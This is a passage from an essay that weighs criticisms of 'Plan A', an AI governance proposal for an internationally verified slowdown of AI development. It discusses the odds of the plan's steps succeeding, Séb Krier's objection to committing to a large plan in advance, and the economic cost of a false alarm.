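Backups also help. If the steps are independent but each has a backup that works half the time when the first attempt fails, each step has a 90% chance of success and the whole plan has a 35% chance. Plan A has several backups, including two ways for each country to disable the other's chips. Greenblatt also thinks a worse or partial version of the plan would still do some good.

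These replies don't work for every plan. Steps that share a cause also fail together, so a backup adds little protection if it too depends on governments being frightened. Success at one step can also make the next less likely. For example, if strict monitoring prevents every accident, voters may wonder why they are paying for it. Mowshowitz says that any account of the future must contain some unlikely events, because real history does. That is a good defence of a scenario's details, such as who wins an election, but a weaker one of steps the plan needs.

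A low chance of completing the plan matters more if leaving it unfinished would make people worse off. Verification equipment is still useful if the treaty fails, but a deal that collapses after ten years of building chips could leave the world in more danger than before.

### Is it a mistake to steer by a plan?

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects to drawing up any large plan in advance. In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says that good government strategies keep many options open. He thinks a step-by-step guide may suit a narrow problem, but starts to resemble central planning when it covers the whole economy. He compares Plan A to a highly leveraged bet because it recommends drastic measures based on disputed assumptions stacked on one another. He adds that detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is.

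Krier thinks people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would understand far less about AI safety if they had stopped at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The AI Futures Project agrees about GPT-2 and says this is why its plan lets AI reach top-expert level before the long pause. It denies proposing a central planner, since private companies would still develop the AI and regulators would forbid only the most dangerous research. It also cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. Events soon diverged from the plans for the Normandy landings, but the Allies could not have coordinated an invasion without them.

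A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, likewise expects the plan to change in practice. Mowshowitz adds that even people who prefer to muddle through should work out their next options. In January 2020, long lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency payments seemed impossible. Governments adopted both within months, and would have done so better if more people had planned for them while they still sounded crazy.

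This answers Krier's objection to preparing a plan better than it answers his objection to committing to one. One reader of the AI Futures Project's reply noted that compulsory transparency, even if it helps regulators learn, is itself a very large change to make at the start. Another doubted that companies and governments would accept it, and a co-author replied that total transparency isn't essential and that weaker versions would fit the plan. That makes the plan more flexible than it looks, though it could also have marked which steps a government can later reverse. Publishing training methods should require much stronger evidence than creating a chip registry, because a government can repeal the registry but can't undo the publication.

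### The cost of a false alarm

For Krier's side, the worst outcome is a drastic slowdown to prevent something that was never going to happen. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that if the world is only on course for a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. This understates the harm of an unnecessary slowdown. Earlier in the same essay, he calls holding back technology historically one of the worst possible bets, because in small doses it causes avoidable poverty and death. Mowshowitz says more clearly that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

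The size of the mistake depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose ordinary AI progress would have added half a percentage point a year to world economic growth, and a ten-year shutdown prevents all of it. The world loses 0.5% of its output in the first year and 1% in the second, rising to 5% in the tenth. The losses add up to more than a quarter of one year's output, or roughly $30 trillion, not counting the effects of any delayed medical treatments.

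Plan A should do much less harm in that world, because its main restriction is a ceiling on capability, which holds nobody back if AI was never going to reach it. People would still lose six months of development, new open-weight models and some privacy. Companies would also have less reason to invent better methods if they had to publish them. Plan A treats this last effect as a benefit because it aims for methods to improve slowly, but the effect is a loss if superintelligence isn't coming.

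Some people argue that even a small chance of superintelligence justifies a slowdown, because the stakes are so high. Let C be the cost of a needless slowdown and B the net benefit of one that is needed and works. Slowing down is worthwhile if the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds

C / (B + C).

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is just under 5%. But a slowdown may be needed and still fail. Suppose a failed slowdown achieves nothing and costs as much as a needless one. The threshold then rises to about 9% if a slowdown has a 52% chance of working, and to about 43% if it has an 11% chance. People who doubt that a treaty would work can therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence of danger than its supporters do, even if both sides agree about the stakes.

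False alarms also reduce trust. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that when an unlikely danger fails to appear, people tend to conclude that it was never possible, and warned that this could make it harder to get attention for the same danger later. He thought fear of looking silly would discourage people from preparing for early AI, and that they should do the work anyway while guarding against the embarrassment.

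People would also need a way to find out that the alarm was false. Under a complete halt they might never know, because nobody would be allowed to build the systems that would settle it. A ceiling that rises on a schedule provides a test. If companies with plenty of chips and money kept failing to reach the level the rules allowed, governments would have good evidence that they had been too worried, and could start removing the restrictions.
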